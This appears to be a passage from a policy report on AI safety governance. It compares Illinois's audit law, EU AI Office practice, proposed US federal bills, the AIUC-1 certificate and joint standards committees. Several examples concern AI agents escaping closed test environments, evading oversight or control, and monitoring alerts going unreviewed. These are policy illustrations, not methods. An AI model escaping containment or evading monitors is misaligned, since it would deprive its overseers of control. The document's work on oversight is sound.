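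Martino Lena's main criticism is that the AI Office enforces definitions that developers partly set themselves. Developers decide, for example, what "safe" means and when to stop testing. Suppose two developers test whether an agent can escape from a closed environment, and the true rate is one escape in 1,000 attempts. The first stops after 100 attempts and has a 90% chance of seeing no escapes. The second makes 10,000 attempts and will almost certainly see some, so the less careful developer will probably report the better result.

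Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without requiring any particular one. The taxonomy would help the AI Office compare the two tests, but neither developer would learn from it how many attempts are enough.

### An audit of the developer's own promises

Illinois's AI safety law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, leaves even more to the developer. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than the laws of California and New York by requiring a yearly independent audit. The audits start in January 2028 and apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

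The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to write and publish a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects. One is the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight mechanisms. A developer might turn this concern into a checkable requirement as follows:

1. It promises in its framework that a person will review every alert from its monitoring system within 24 hours.
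2. The auditor takes a sample of 200 alerts and finds that staff reviewed 30 of them late.
3. The auditor reports the deviation, the developer's explanation and any recommendations.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
5. The state's attorney general can sue, because failing to comply with one's own framework is a violation.

A developer that promised to review alerts within 30 days might have passed the same audit. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise little, although they must publish their promises and justify any material change. The fines are also small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

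The auditor must have relevant expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. However, the developer chooses the auditor and can restrict note-taking and copying.

The law covers only catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The law does not address fairness. If each wrongful refusal caused $80 in damage, a single incident would have to include more than 12.5 million of them to exceed the $1 billion threshold, and even then refusals would probably not count as any of the listed kinds of conduct.

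One of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national and international standards. This gives standards bodies a chance to influence developers, because a developer could adopt a good published requirement on monitoring instead of writing its own. The law does not say which standards to use.

### Who approves the evaluators?

Proposals for a federal law also rely on outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require independent audits and set different duties for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

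Anthropic circulated a different bill, which Politico published on 16 October. A spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework, in which Anthropic (2026) called for testing, external evaluators, disclosure and accountability to government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it.

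Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the FRONTIER Act with Anthropic's bill. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to meet standards and obtain a licence, while Anthropic's bill would let them certify themselves. Under Anthropic's bill, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to make its own case to a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators.

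Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI wrote on X that auditors under this bill would compete to be the least bothersome, Hashim reports. If one evaluator charges $2 million for a three-month examination and another charges $500,000 for a three-week one, a developer that only needs a completed evaluation will choose the second. The rule against payment by results does not prevent this, because the developer can choose a different evaluator next year.

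Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping suggests that a strict certifier can still attract business if buyers are hard to convince. But if a law requires developers to hire an evaluator and sets no standards for evaluators, a developer can comply without convincing buyers. Such a law could therefore reward strictness less than a voluntary market does.

One argument for involving a court is that a government could use a blocking power against a company it dislikes. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch, and also credits the bill with good provisions on company security and on failures to contain a model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates objected that it would make dangerous models harder to stop.

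Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower overall pace. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that under these principles government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks from biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could use a defined administrative process to block a model's release, or its training or use inside a company.

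Embedded evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices. They might notice that staff had started to ignore a monitoring system's alerts, which a yearly audit could miss. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, and Hungary has proposed something similar for the EU.

None of these proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's outline was received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to act, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects the president to veto any bill. If either federal bill passed, it would override the Illinois law, possibly before the first audit.

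### Certificates and protocols

The federal proposals and the laws of Illinois and the EU cover developers of large models. A company that builds a refund agent on somebody else's model can instead seek a private certificate called AIUC-1. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up that also works on insurance for AI agents.

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements under six principles: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a support service, describes technical tests at least every quarter and a yearly audit of controls. According to Sensiba, an audit firm, auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it is certified. This tests an agent more directly than an audit of its developer's management system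 does.

AIUC updates the requirements quarterly, which it can do partly because it doesn't need national standards bodies to agree. It worked with MITRE (a US research organisation), the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry group) and a Stanford laboratory. More than 250 security leaders at large companies back it. Sensiba's list of contributors includes no union or consumer group.

These members may influence what the tests look for. Adversarial prompts would not reveal the refund agent's wrongful refusals. Detecting those requires a test with ordinary claims, which the reliability principle would allow. The word "society" gives little indication of whether fairness is covered, since it could refer to discrimination or to help with building weapons. Schellman (2026), which became the first authorised auditor in February, called AIUC-1 "the Security Standard for AI Agents" in its announcement's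 headline and a security, safety and reliability standard in the text.

A company that fails gets no certificate, which matters only if buyers or insurers want one. LRQA, another audit firm, reports that certification enabled ElevenLabs to insure its voice agents. Insurers have good reason to care about losses that certified agents cause, but only if those losses lead to claims, and customers who lose $80 rarely sue. The audit firms' praise for AIUC-1 is also weak evidence that it reduces harm, because they sell the audits.

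The Agentic AI Foundation focuses more on what agents can communicate than on certificates. The 2025 specification of its Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. If the household agent's software never shows the owner a request for approval, the shop's checkout will still accept the order. Developers already use the foundation's protocols, so a field for recording approval could reach many agents quickly, but someone else would have to decide which purchases need approval.

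### What a new body would add, and what it would cost

These schemes provide more people to check developers than to write the criteria. The auditor in Illinois checks the developer against its own promises, and the AI Office relies partly on the developer's definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same gap in a proposal from OpenAI, which specified the override of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that everything else depended on.

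A new body could fill this gap by, for instance, specifying how many attempts an escape test needs, or how often a company should slip known mistakes into a reviewer's work. It would also give people one place to complain about harms that fall between mandates. Having sole responsibility for agents, it couldn't justify sending them elsewhere. At present, a consumer group worried about the refund agent's vouchers could reasonably approach ETSI, SC 42 or IMDA, and each could say that another body was better placed to help.

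However, a new body might still overlook neglected harms. SC 42's mandate covers all of AI, yet in June 2026 it still had no project with agents in its title. A new body would need a mandate that explicitly covers people who do not use the agent.

A new body would also take time to produce a standard. SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001 more than five and a half years after its first meeting. At that pace, a new committee that first met in April 2027 would publish an equivalent standard in December 2032. Experts wrote the EU code much faster, but they had a law to interpret and an existing Commission office to organise them.

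A new body would probably recruit from the existing ones. One official estimated that only five people actually write the European standards. If that is right and two of them moved to a new body, the committee would lose 40% of its writers while its most important drafts were late. The new body might then duplicate existing work on logging and access control, although the most common request in the US inquiry was to extend existing frameworks.

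The most serious danger for a new body is capture by the companies it serves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. This objection doesn't depend on doubting Amodei's sincerity, and Amodei also rejects self-regulation as a complete solution because one company's defection could put the public at risk. But a new body would need people who understand the latest models, and most of those people work for a few developers. Existing committees have the same problem, although AI companies have more difficulty dominating a committee that deals with many industries.

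The EU has tried one modest safeguard in the AI Act's advisory forum. According to Uuk, the forum's members elected two co-chairs in November, one from a digital rights group to represent non-commercial views and one from an analytics company to represent commercial views. The forum only gives advice, but a body that writes criteria could have two co-chairs chosen the same way.

A standard can also make the design it adopts hard to replace. Suppose a new body required a person to approve every purchase above €100 in a pop-up window. Developers would build the windows, and auditors would learn to check them. If somebody later found that people make fewer mistakes when they have 24 hours to cancel a purchase, an agent that used a cancellation period instead of the window would fail the audit. The body could reduce this risk by specifying the result, for example that no purchase above €100 becomes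 final without the owner's informed consent. The risk is greater if only one body is responsible, because no competing standard would allow the better design.

Such assumptions can also harm small developers. In their review of the US inquiry, Wallsten and Lam report the App Association's warning that guidance written for companies with enormous computing capacity would exclude small ones.

### One text with two owners

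A joint arrangement avoids some of these drawbacks. Two existing bodies, such as SC 42 and SC 27, would write and approve one text on a subject they share. SC 42 already does this with other committees, and medical device bodies combined safety and security without creating a new institution.

Looser links are easier to set up but achieve less. The Cloud Security Alliance lets companies add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entry in its own security registry, so buyers can see both in one place. In Singapore, IMDA refers readers to the Cyber Security Agency's text. Neither arrangement requires the two groups of specialists to agree on what a company should do when their advice conflicts.

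Human approval is a good subject for a joint text. An attacker might forge the household owner's approval of a purchase, which is the kind of problem SC 27 handles. The owner might also approve a purchase without reading the request, which is the kind SC 42 handles. A single requirement could cover both: "The payment system shall accept an approval only from the owner's own login, and the operator shall test every six months whether owners notice a wrong amount or recipient."

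A joint text needs a shared definition of harm. If each committee kept its own, SC 27 could consider the job finished once nobody could forge an approval. A suitable definition might be "a loss to any person the agent affects, whether or not that person uses it and whether or not anyone intended the loss". Writing the text jointly does not guarantee such a definition. Three US agencies agreed on the definition of a control incident, for example, but it probably leaves out the wrongful refusals.

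The two bodies also need a rule for conflicts. The Illinois General Assembly included one for overlapping state and federal laws. The state can designate federal rules that are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, and a developer that meets those rules then complies with the state law. This works well for deadlines, since a 24-hour deadline for reporting an incident is clearly stricter than a 72-hour one. It does not work when two rules require opposite actions.

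Suppose the online shop refuses 1,000 claims a month. SC 42 wants it to keep the agent's logs for 12 months so that customers can contest refusals. SC 27 wants it to delete them after 30 days, because a thief could use the addresses in them. Each committee could call its own rule the stricter one, so it is more useful to compare the losses to customers:

- **Deleting after 30 days:** if 20 wrongly refused customers a month complain too late to find the evidence, they lose 20 × $80 = $1,600.
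- **Keeping everything for 12 months:** the shop holds records of 11,000 more claims. If the chance of a theft is 1% a month and each stolen record costs a customer $50, the expected extra loss is 11,000 × $50 × 0.01 = $5,500 a month.
- **Keeping the logs but removing addresses after 30 days:** if a stolen record without an address costs the customer $5, the expected extra loss is $550 a month.

The third option is the best, and neither committee would necessarily have proposed it alone. These figures are invented. Real ones would be uncertain, so the rule also needs a way to settle disputes. For instance, if the committees did not agree within 90 days, their parent, JTC 1, could decide.

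Finally, the text needs a named owner. Both committees would approve it, but one would answer questions, collect reports of failures and start revisions. ISO's rules for joint working groups already require the committees to agree which of them has administrative responsibility. The four responsibilities in the EU code suggest a further division, in which somebody outside both committees could check whether companies that follow the text still cause the harms it was meant to prevent.

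A joint text would still be voluntary, and the two committees have no power to inspect anyone. This matters less because Illinois and the EU can already check and punish developers. A developer in Illinois could put the joint requirement on approvals in its framework, and from 2028 an auditor would have a more definite requirement to check than one in the developer's own words. The joint text would do less for the refund shop's customers, because the Illinois law does not apply to the shop. A buyer, an insurer or another law would have to make the requirement binding on the shop.
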